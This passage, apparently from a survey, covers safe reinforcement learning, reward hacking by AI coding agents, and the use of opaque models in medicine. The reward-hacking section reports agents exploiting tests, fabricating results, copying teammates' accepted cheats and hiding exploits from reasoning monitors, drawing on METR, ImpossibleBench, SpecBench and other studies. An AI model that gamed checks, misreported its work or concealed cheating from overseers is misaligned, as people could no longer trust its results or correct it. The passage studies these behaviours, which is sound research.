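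Off-policy evaluation is much less important in data-centre cooling, because operators can alternate between the old and new methods in one building and compare days with similar weather. A sepsis patient receives only one course of treatment, and the outcome that matters may come 90 days later. Doctors also can't learn much by watching what happens. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes the effect of a dose on one patient as "largely unknowable" because sepsis is so complex.

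DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane later ran live experiments at two other sites. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports savings of about 9% at the first site and 13% at the second. The first was a university campus and the second a mixed-use commercial building, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). These buildings were harder to control than data centres because demand changed as people came and went.

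In these experiments, the program recommended targets, such as temperatures, and the existing controllers implemented them. The program first discarded any action it classified as unsafe. If none remained, it handed control back to the ordinary system. Otherwise it usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. Occasionally it tried one whose effect was uncertain, to learn more, which a hospital could not let a program do with patients.

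According to the survey, two field experiments are not evidence of lasting, widespread use. The survey also does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning. A program that predicts the effect of each setting and picks the best one may be doing predictive control, an older engineering method. The energy savings are the same under either label.

### What a stricter safety limit costs

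Both cases involve the same trade-off. Let B(π) be the benefit of following a policy π, and let H(π) be the event that it causes serious harm. The developer wants to

maximise E[B(π)] subject to P(H(π)) ≤ δ,

where E means the average and δ is the highest acceptable probability of harm. Lowering δ can only remove policies from consideration, so the best available benefit stays the same or falls. The fall is the price of the stricter limit. A penalty, like the one Festor and colleagues used, is an indirect way of solving the same problem. The developer maximises E[B(π)] − λ × P(H(π)) and raises λ until the probability of harm is below δ.

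In a data centre, the extra energy needed for a safety margin is fairly easy to calculate. Suppose that the temperature must stay below 27°C and that predictions of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. To keep the chance of exceeding 27°C below 2.5%, the program has to aim for 26.0°C. To keep it below 0.1%, the program has to aim for about 25.5°C. If each extra degree of cooling uses 4% more energy, moving to the lower target uses a little over 2% more. If better predictions reduced the standard deviation to 0.25°C, the program could keep the chance below 0.1% while aiming for 26.2°C, which would avoid that extra energy use.

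The main obstacle for a new treatment policy is proving that it meets the limit. If none of n patients suffered harm, the true probability of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Suppose researchers again have 10,000 five-step histories, and treatment harmed none of the patients whose histories match the new policy. The survival gains below are invented.

| Chance that doctors choose the recommended dose at each step | Matching histories | Highest plausible probability of harm | Extra survivors per 1,000 patients |
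|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7,738 | 0.04% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3,277 | 0.09% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 313 | 1% | 25 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 63% | 40 |

A hospital that accepts a 1% probability of harm can use the third policy and save 25 more patients per 1,000. If it lowers the limit to 0.1%, it has to use the second policy, which saves 10 more. At 0.05%, it can use only the first, which saves two more. The fourth policy fails every reasonable limit even if it is perfectly safe, because three patient histories are too few to establish its safety. A policy that killed one patient in ten would usually look just as good on three histories, so the hospital has good reason to reject both.

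New data can ease this restriction without changing the limit. If a trial led doctors to follow the fourth policy 50% of the time at each step instead of 20%, the next 10,000 histories would include about 313 matches instead of three. The patients in the trial would bear the risk, so researchers would need to start with decisions where doctors are already unsure which treatment is better, such as when to add vasopressin. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* recommends requiring more evidence when a system's actions take effect sooner and are harder to reverse. By that standard, a program that sets drug doses directly needs much stronger evidence than one that suggests a question for a trial.

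## AI agents that earn the score without doing the task

Google's cooling program could try unfamiliar settings because its score, the energy used, was close to what the company wanted to reduce. Many scores match the goal less closely. For example, someone who asks an AI agent for a working program may check the result only by running some tests, and the agent can pass these with a program that doesn't work. Such a program counts as a novel solution, since it scores well and no competent programmer would have proposed it, but it is novel only because it doesn't do the task. Researchers call earning a score this way reward hacking, and each method an exploit.

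### How a wider search can give a worse result

People choose a score because, among the solutions they have in mind, better ones score higher, but a strong search also finds solutions that nobody considered. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts its customer files, and it scores candidates on 100 tests. Four of the tests contain mistakes, so a correct program would fail them.

| Candidate, in the order the search finds them | Tests passed (the proxy) | Real files sorted correctly (the true value) |
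|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple program that mishandles unusual names | 70 | 72% |
| 2. Improved version | 85 | 86% |
| 3. Version that is correct in almost every case | 96 | 99% |
| 4. The third version, with special exceptions for two faulty tests | 98 | 93% |
| 5. Table of the expected test answers | 100 | 0% |

The search keeps the candidate that passes the most tests. If it stops after three candidates, the company gets a program that sorts 99% of its files. If it continues to the fifth, the score rises from 96 to 100, but the company gets a program that sorts nothing. The company had good reason to trust its tests after three candidates, because the correlation between test score and the share of files sorted was almost 1, but across all five candidates the correlation is −0.23.

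Even a rare exploit can win if the search is wide enough. If one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit with a perfect score, a search through 100 candidates has about a 1% chance of finding one, while one through 50,000 has a 99% chance. The ordinary prediction errors in the search for wireless components were less harmful, because a wider search still improved the winner's true quality on average.

### A racing boat and a 20-metre lens

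OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a high score would reflect a good race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there without finishing the course, often crashing and catching fire, and scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) explains that rewards for intermediate steps can make a task easier to learn but can also change which policy is best. The agent had learned a better policy for the score it was given, so the fault lay in the researchers' choice of score.

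Researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures had seen such results for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of these researchers' stories. In one, creatures selected for average speed over the ground became tall, rigid towers that fell over. In another, a repair program made faulty sorting code return an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. A search for lens designs beat earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Lehman and colleagues point out that scores often leave out things experts know but never thought to specify.

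### Measuring a model that cheats

Exploits now make it harder to measure what the strongest AI models can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates these models, estimates their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a method that the task disallowed. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

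| How METR counts runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting the runs as failures could underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR without data on several informative long tasks.

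According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. If a hypothetical model completed 90% of four-hour tasks and 80% of 16-hour tasks, and its log odds of success kept falling by the same amount each time the length quadrupled, its time horizon would be about 170 hours. If it completed 82% of the 16-hour tasks instead, its time horizon would be about 350 hours, and five tasks are too few to tell 80% from 82%.

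METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions. The problem is not limited to tests, since METR also learned of incidents of misbehaviour and its concealment during OpenAI's internal use of the model.

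### How often coding agents exploit tests

Rates of cheating vary widely between benchmarks, partly because some leave the agent no honest way to pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in two sets of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. When they altered one expected answer per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real software projects but 2.9% of the shorter puzzles. When they instead added a test that contradicted an existing one, it passed 54% of the software tasks.

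*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts, such as skipping a required check. The rate of taking shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model attempted only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks. If each counts as one trial, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. Models with rates near zero on the standard tasks took shortcuts more often on harder versions.

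A third benchmark compares two sets of tests for the same program. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked agents to build 30 pieces of software, ranging from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the features as a real user would. The measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

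The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. For Claude Code, one of the agents, the pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates tended to be larger for larger programs. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

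Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent clearly exploited the tests by submitting a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a compiler. But an agent that builds each feature honestly and fails to make the features work together also has a gap. In both cases, the user sees test results that overstate the program's quality.

Longer searches did not reliably close the gap between the visible and hidden scores, and the largest gaps often grew. This resembles the customer-file example but is weaker evidence, because a gap can grow when the visible score rises and the hidden score stays the same.

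Stronger models generally had smaller gaps in SpecBench but higher cheating rates in ImpossibleBench. This is probably because they are better both at building the real program when that is possible and at getting past a contradictory test when only cheating will pass it.

### Instructions and examples

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when given a loose instruction. When Zhong and colleagues told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, the rate fell to 1%. On the software tasks, letting agents hand a flawed task back to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

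*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how other agents' work affects whether an agent cheats. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test and was told not to write code just to pass that test. In the main experiments, which used one OpenAI model, 7% of agents working alone broke this rule. The rate rose to 44% when agents were also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

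Agents may copy a teammate's cheat because its acceptance works as permission, or because the code shows them a method. Vaid's results support both explanations. When only the label on the cheat changed, agents copied it far more often if it was labelled "accepted". Most still copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 59 of 172 cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. The label "accepted" was true information about the check, unlike the irrelevant labels that led another agent to search the web during maths problems.

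Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. All the problems had the same kind of flaw, so this doesn't show how the model would behave on other tasks.

### Whether the habit spreads

An agent that has exploited one test may start to misbehave in unrelated ways. It may also cheat again, and there is good evidence for this. Vaid gave agents a second problem with no record of teammates' work. Of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. Much of this effect depended on the conversation so far, as the rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes.

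EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that after OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models were trained on some exploits, they used other exploits more often, even without being asked. Qwen models did so only when asked. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes this kind of transfer to training against imperfect checks, which can teach a model to aim for whatever the check consistently rewards. The X-ray networks learned to use hospital markings in much the same way.

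Evidence for a wider spread is mixed. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit coding tests also went on to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. Three later studies tried to produce similar effects in models whose weights are public:

- Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found inconsistent effects. One of their worst models tried to frame a colleague in 65% of trials of one scenario, but misbehaved in 5.5% or fewer in three other evaluations.
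- Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clear spread in Llama-3.3-70B. Runs that learned to exploit tests became more misaligned, while runs that didn't learn this showed no such increase.
- Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, trained two models that became frequent exploiters of coding tests, including unfamiliar ones. They found almost no change in other behaviour.

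The studies differ in many ways at once. In the first two, the models learned about the exploits from instructions or training documents, while Yudelson and Ivanov let their models discover them. Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks also required more varied exploits than Golechha and colleagues' tasks did. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect their models learned a set of tricks and not a general disposition, but they cannot rule out that longer training would have changed the models more. A developer who finds exploits therefore has reason to check for wider misbehaviour, but cannot assume it will be there.

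### Changes that reduce exploits

The most direct remedy is to fix the check. Thaman made the test environments harder to exploit, for instance by blocking access to files used only for grading. This cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without reducing success on the tasks. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests from the agents nearly eliminated successful cheating but also made honest work worse. The difference makes sense because programmers can learn from tests but have no honest use for files used only for grading.

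A developer can also reduce hacking by changing the training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares four interventions, all of which brought the hacking rate below 20%. The two that best preserved genuine performance were subtracting a penalty from the reward when the developer detects an exploit, and removing exploits from the examples the model learns from beforehand. In one model, larger penalties also reduced hacking on two other sets of coding tasks, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other.

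How large a penalty has to be depends on detection. Suppose that an honest attempt succeeds with probability h and earns 1 when it does. An exploit always passes the tests, but the developer detects it with probability d and then replaces the reward of 1 with a penalty of p. Honest work earns more on average when

p > (1 − h) / d − 1.

If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and the developer detects half the exploits, any penalty above 0.6 is enough. If the developer detects only 5%, the penalty has to exceed 15. A lower honest success rate also raises the required penalty, which fits Thaman's finding that harder tasks lead to more exploits.

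Penalising exploits can make them harder to detect, because an undetected exploit still earns the full reward. Vaid describes earlier research in which a monitor read a model's reasoning and the monitor's judgement counted towards the reward. Under strong optimisation, the model kept exploiting the tests but stopped revealing this in its reasoning. METR therefore found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly. If a later model appears to cheat less, METR would want to know whether it is just hiding its cheating better.

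Another method, inoculation prompting, is meant to keep models that learn to exploit tests from misbehaving in other ways. During training, the developer tells the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this setting. Jose and Stastny's models still learned to exploit the tests, but they otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. Models trained beforehand on documents with the same message described reward hacking favourably and then became more misaligned than models trained without the documents.

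### Telling an exploit from a legitimate surprise

A strange solution with a high score may be an exploit or a discovery, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. One check is to test the result on a second measure that the search did not optimise. The boat agent fails when measured by finishing time. Halicin passed such a check when it killed bacteria in mice. Thompson's circuit also did its intended task, despite its odd design, as long as the chip stayed near its usual temperature.

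The second measure has to be independent of the first. New tests by the same programmer may contain the same mistaken assumption, and another run in the same simulator will have the same bugs. A measure can also lose its independence, as in one story collected by Lehman and colleagues. A researcher used a separate test environment to measure how fast digital organisms replicated, and removed any mutant that was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's inputs, so the test no longer showed how they behaved elsewhere.

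The search also must not use the second measure to choose its answer. Suppose half of strange, high-scoring solutions are exploits, and 5% of exploits and 90% of genuine solutions pass the second measure. If each solution is checked once, only about 5% of those that pass are exploits. But an agent that can submit 100 different exploits and keep whichever passes has a 99% chance of getting at least one through.

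The other check is to describe the solution to the person who set the task and ask whether they would accept it. They can reject the repaired sorting program once they hear that it returns an empty list, without anyone explaining why the solution works. Move 37 would pass because it was legal and AlphaGo's task was to win under the rules of Go. Most software tasks don't have such complete rules, so someone has to supply the missing requirements when they see the result.

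A description of what an agent did should come from a record of its actions, because the agent's own account may be misleading. In 72% of the exploits that Thaman found, the model's written reasoning included an explicit justification. One model made up its results and described this as producing a valid submission under time pressure. Other AI models can help read the records, but in ImpossibleBench they caught only 42–65% of cheating attempts on the larger software tasks, compared with 86–89% on puzzles.

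The two checks can disagree. A second optical calculation might confirm that the design with the 20-metre lens focuses light well, but the customer would still refuse it. People can reject good solutions out of habit, as the commentators who thought move 37 was a mistake nearly did. In such cases, an independent measure is the better guide.

Whether a shortcut counts as an exploit can depend on what the person wanted. Yudelson and Ivanov asked a model to speed up a calculation, and it computed some results in advance to reuse while the timer was running. They counted this as an exploit because they wanted to time the calculation itself. Someone who needed the same results many times a day might have been glad to have them stored.

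## Whether to trust accurate but opaque predictions when errors are costly

A developer who suspects that an agent has exploited a test can run its program on new files, but a doctor who gets a surprising prediction usually has to act before anyone knows whether it was right, and a mistake may kill the patient. Researchers disagree about what would justify relying on an opaque model in such cases. Some think good test results are enough. Others want a model that people can read, or evidence that the whole process behind a prediction is reliable.

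### Tested accuracy instead of an explanation

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has never met the standard of explanation that critics want AI to meet. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. The argument has three premises:

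1. In medicine, the evidence that a treatment works is often sounder than the theory of why it works.
2. Experienced doctors also rely on associations that they can't fully put into words, so an opaque model doesn't bring in a new kind of ignorance.
3. If the more accurate of two systems is opaque, choosing the other one leads to more missed diagnoses and needless tests.

If these are right, good test results can be enough to justify using a system, though only for the task that the tests covered.

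The history of medicine supports the first premise. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Researchers also expected beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a trial early because the people taking them were getting more lung cancer than the control group.

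But a drug trial measures the drug's effect on patients, whereas the pneumonia models' accuracy on old records did not measure how using them would affect patients. London's position allows for this, because he would restrict each system to the decisions for which it had been validated and test it against ordinary care on new patients before hospitals adopted it.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) argue in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that many algorithms also differ from aspirin because they change as they take in new data, while aspirin works the same way every year. Even if a hospital froze the model, the world around it would still change. In their example, a toxic factory raises the risk of severe cancer in one postcode, so a model is rightly more likely to give a serious diagnosis when a patient from there has an unclear scan. Five years later the factory has closed,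 but the model still makes the same adjustment and overdiagnoses. Some patients then have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them. Nobody sees what would have happened to these patients without surgery, so Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal the overtreatment.

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* raises an objection that clinical trials cannot resolve. Even a system with excellent medical results may leave patients without reasons they can weigh against their own values. And if a hospital gives a scarce treatment to one patient over another, the second patient may be entitled to reasons people can follow and evaluate. This objection is strongest for decisions about how to allocate resources and matters less for questions of fact, such as whether a scan shows a fracture.

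### Choosing a model that people can read

London's third premise matters only where the opaque system is more accurate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, disputes that it usually is. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on properly prepared data with meaningful features, such as age or number of past arrests.

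Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and the company keeps its formula secret. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is just as accurate. The secret formula therefore gives the courts no extra accuracy, though both models may still be too inaccurate to decide whether someone goes to prison.

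Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the researchers find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. Correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

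Opacity has practical costs in court as well. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so a judge has to combine its score with that information by hand, and many judges may not know this. Typing errors are another problem. If each of 130 answers has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a form contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%.

A judge can check two or three facts against a defendant's file, but would struggle to check 130 or to guess how much an error in one of them had changed the score.

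Rudin's position is hardest to defend for data without meaningful features, such as the pixels of an X-ray. She accepts that deep neural networks do much better on images, but says developers can build some kinds of interpretability into them without losing accuracy. As of 2018, she had not come across a high-stakes problem that needed a completely opaque model. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, question whether restricting medicine to interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI there. Developers can settle much of this for a given task by fitting both kinds of model and comparing them. An opaque model is hard to justify if an interpretable one is just as accurate.

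A readable model doesn't show what causes the outcome. Carriero and colleagues warn that the weights in a transparent regression are no more reliable as estimates of causal effects than the output of a method for explaining neural networks. A doctor who can read every rule in a model may be more tempted to act on a rule that reflects only a correlation.

Caruana says in his interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal that many doctors just want a red, yellow or green signal and would look further only if the model strongly disagreed with them. He also says that every model trained on medical data has learned roughly half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. Interpretability may therefore help most before a hospital adopts the model, when specialists can look for such errors and correct them.

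### Trusting the process

Durán and Jongsma think that demanding transparency often just moves the problem of trust elsewhere. If a second program produces rules meant to show how a diagnostic network works, the doctor then has to trust that program, which may itself be opaque and may leave out variables that matter.

They rely instead on a philosophical view called reliabilism. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. Most people trust their eyesight on this basis. Durán and Jongsma apply the same idea to algorithms and call it computational reliabilism:

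1. A doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if a reliable process produced it.
2. Several kinds of evidence can show that a process is reliable. Researchers can compare its results with known answers and experimental data, and check that the results don't depend on arbitrary details of the model. They can also examine its record of successes and failures, and ask experts to assess it.
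3. None of this requires anyone to follow the algorithm's calculations.

Durán and Jongsma insist that this conclusion about what a doctor may believe doesn't settle what the doctor should do. Suppose a reliable algorithm warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe. Another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both doctors can accept the prediction, and a more detailed explanation of it would not show which of them is right.

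Véliz and colleagues doubt that belief and action are so separate. A program that recommends chemotherapy may contain a judgement about how much pain an extra month of life is worth. If the patient and doctor can't see that judgement, they can't reject it. Durán and Jongsma respond to such worries by proposing that the system offer several treatments, with their risks, and let the patient choose. This helps, but ranking the treatments by survival time would still prioritize length of life.

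Véliz and colleagues also point out that Durán and Jongsma say their approach does not require transparency, yet elsewhere describe transparency as necessary for establishing reliability. Durán and Jongsma's argument works better if transparency is just one more kind of evidence, useful when available.

Later work extends the list of evidence. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, says that an algorithm's reliability depends on how people use and maintain it as well as on how they specified and coded it. That partly answers the factory example, because a hospital that hadn't rechecked its model for five years would have lost some of its justification for trusting it. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) also calls for periodic reassessment, since AI systems keep changing once in use.

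*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes complementarity as a further sign of reliability. A person and a model are complementary if they do better together than either does alone. The paper treats a reliable result as a defeasible reason, meaning one that a doctor may act on unless other evidence outweighs it. This describes medical decisions more realistically than simple trust or distrust does, but it requires doctors to recognise when other evidence outweighs the result.

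### What explanation methods show

Many developers hope to keep the accuracy of an opaque model and add an explanation afterwards. One common kind of explanation, a saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Another, SHAP, divides the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction among the features. Each feature's share is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

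For example, suppose that a model's average predicted risk of kidney disease is 10%. If it knows only that a patient takes insulin, it predicts 30%. If it knows only that the patient is under 50, it predicts 15%, and if it knows both, 45%. Then

- insulin adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its share is 25 points;
- age adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its share is 10 points.

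The two shares add up to 35 points, the difference between 45% and 10%. But 10 of those points appear only when the patient is both young and taking insulin. SHAP divides them equally, so a doctor who sees only the shares can't tell that the combination matters.

The larger danger is that a patient will read the shares as advice. SHAP ranked insulin first in Carriero and colleagues' simulated kidney data, but a patient who stopped taking it would probably have become sicker without avoiding kidney disease. Carriero and colleagues conclude that such methods describe the patterns a model has learned but don't explain the illness.

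Rudin criticises saliency maps for explaining too little. She shows two almost identical maps for a photograph of a dog, one meant to explain why the picture might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a flute. More generally, she argues that an explanation can't match an opaque model perfectly, since a perfect match would make the opaque model unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which explanations belong to the other 10%.

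In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) criticize the use of current explanation methods for decisions about individual patients. A doctor needs reason to think a particular prediction is correct, but these methods show, at best, what influenced it. A network can use the right part of a lung image and still give the wrong diagnosis. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend validating medical models thoroughly instead of requiring explanations from every one.

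Some experiments support them. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes one in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained networks. In another, explanations with no real information produced about as much trust as genuine ones. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* adds that different methods can give conflicting results and that their results can be unstable.

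Hatherley and colleagues nevertheless defend the methods. They point out that human experts often give explanations that don't match how they reached a judgement, and that people still find these useful. Scientists also learn from models they know are simplified. In one study, explanations helped people predict how a system's output would change if its input changed. A doctor who can do this understands something about the system, even without knowing its internal calculations. Hatherley and colleagues would combine such explanations with information about who built the system, what data they used and where it tends to fail.

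This defence establishes less than a doctor might want, because someone can predict a model's output without knowing whether it is right. The methods are more clearly useful for checking the model as a whole, which Ghassemi herself recommends, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. An engineer who looks at a thousand saliency maps may notice that they keep highlighting the metal token in the corner of the X-ray, but a doctor who sees one map highlighting part of a lung learns very little about whether the patient has pneumonia. Even the engineer can't rely on the maps alone, since Hatherley and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations sometimes fail to reveal spurious correlations.

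### Why an accuracy figure may not cover the next patient

London, Durán and Jongsma, and Ghassemi and colleagues all place great weight on testing. But a test result is an average, and Grote and Buchholz note that high average accuracy can hide how uncertain a model's prediction is for a particular patient. They compare this to a well-known problem in probability theory, that everyone belongs to many groups at once. A model might be right for 95% of all patients, 90% of women over 70 and 75% of patients with a rare blood disorder. A 72-year-old woman with the disorder belongs to all three groups, and there may be too few patients like her to calculate a separate accuracy figure.

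Some of the uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data. In *Time to reality check the promises of machine learning-powered precision medicine*, Wilkinson, Arnold and colleagues (2020) compare health to rolling two dice. Seven is the most likely total, but knowing this isn't enough to predict the next roll.

The figure may also come from the wrong population. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a review of 82 studies that compared deep learning with health professionals in diagnosing disease from images. Only 20 tested their algorithm on patients from outside the original source, and only 14 compared it with professionals on such patients. A Google system for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes later performed poorly in clinics in Thailand because the rooms were badly lit.

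A third problem arises when the model surprises the doctor. As a made-up example, suppose a model and a doctor each assess 1,000 patients for a disease, and their errors are independent.

| Type of case | Patients | Model's accuracy | Doctor's accuracy | How often the model is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 98% | 90% | 84% |
| Unusual | 100 | 68% | 90% | 19% |
| All | 1,000 | 95% | 90% | 68% |

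The model is right 95% of the time overall, but only 68% of the time when the doctor disagrees with it, which is the only time its advice can change the decision. If the doctor followed the model in routine cases and ignored it in unusual ones, 97.2% of the diagnoses would be correct, more than either could achieve alone. But an opaque model doesn't show whether a case is routine or unusual, and the doctor may not know either. A surprising output could be based on a sign of disease that people overlook, or it could be a mistake.

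The harm from each kind of error also matters. If missing a disease is ten times as harmful as ordering an unnecessary test, the doctor should order the test whenever the chance of disease is above 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose the table's 19% also applies when the model warns of disease and the doctor sees none. The doctor is probably right, but should still order the test. Starting a dangerous treatment on the same evidence would be a mistake.

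### How doctors respond to predictions and explanations

An explanation would be valuable if it helped doctors separate the two kinds of case. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether it does in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure from patient descriptions that included a chest X-ray. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

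Each clinician first saw two cases without AI, then six with predictions, three from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations in the form of highlighted areas on the X-ray. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

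| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 |
| Standard predictions with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 |

The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy much more than the standard ones raised it. The explanations highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have warned the doctors, but they recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, with a margin of error from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The study used written cases, so doctors with real patients might be more careful, or less careful because they are busier.

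Experience gives some protection against wrong advice from AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were right about 20% of the time and the very experienced ones about 46%. Training in AI may not be enough to prevent such mistakes. In a 2025 preprint, Qazi and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. One group received advice from a language model with deliberate errors in half the cases and scored 73%, while the group whose advice had no deliberate errors scored 85%.

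Doctors also reject good advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that access to accurate predictions did not improve professional radiologists' diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial with 50 doctors, in which those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The pairings of doctor and model did not achieve complementarity, because they did worse than the model alone.

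The evidence on explanations is mixed. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Senoner and others in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system's output came with saliency maps. They were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. But other studies in the same review found that explanations sometimes increased over-reliance or made the joint performance of person and system worse. *To explain or not to explain?* also reports evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

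The kind of task may account for part of this difference. A lesion has a specific location, so a radiologist can look where the map points and judge whether a lesion is there. In the respiratory failure cases, clinicians had to weigh the X-ray against symptoms and blood tests, and no single place in the image could confirm the answer.

### The MASAI mammography trial

Swedish researchers measured how an opaque system affected patients in a randomised trial called MASAI. Between 2021 and 2022 they assigned about 106,000 women attending breast screening to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, a neural network gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read those with lower scores while two read those with the highest. The system also marked suspicious areas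 for the radiologists to examine.

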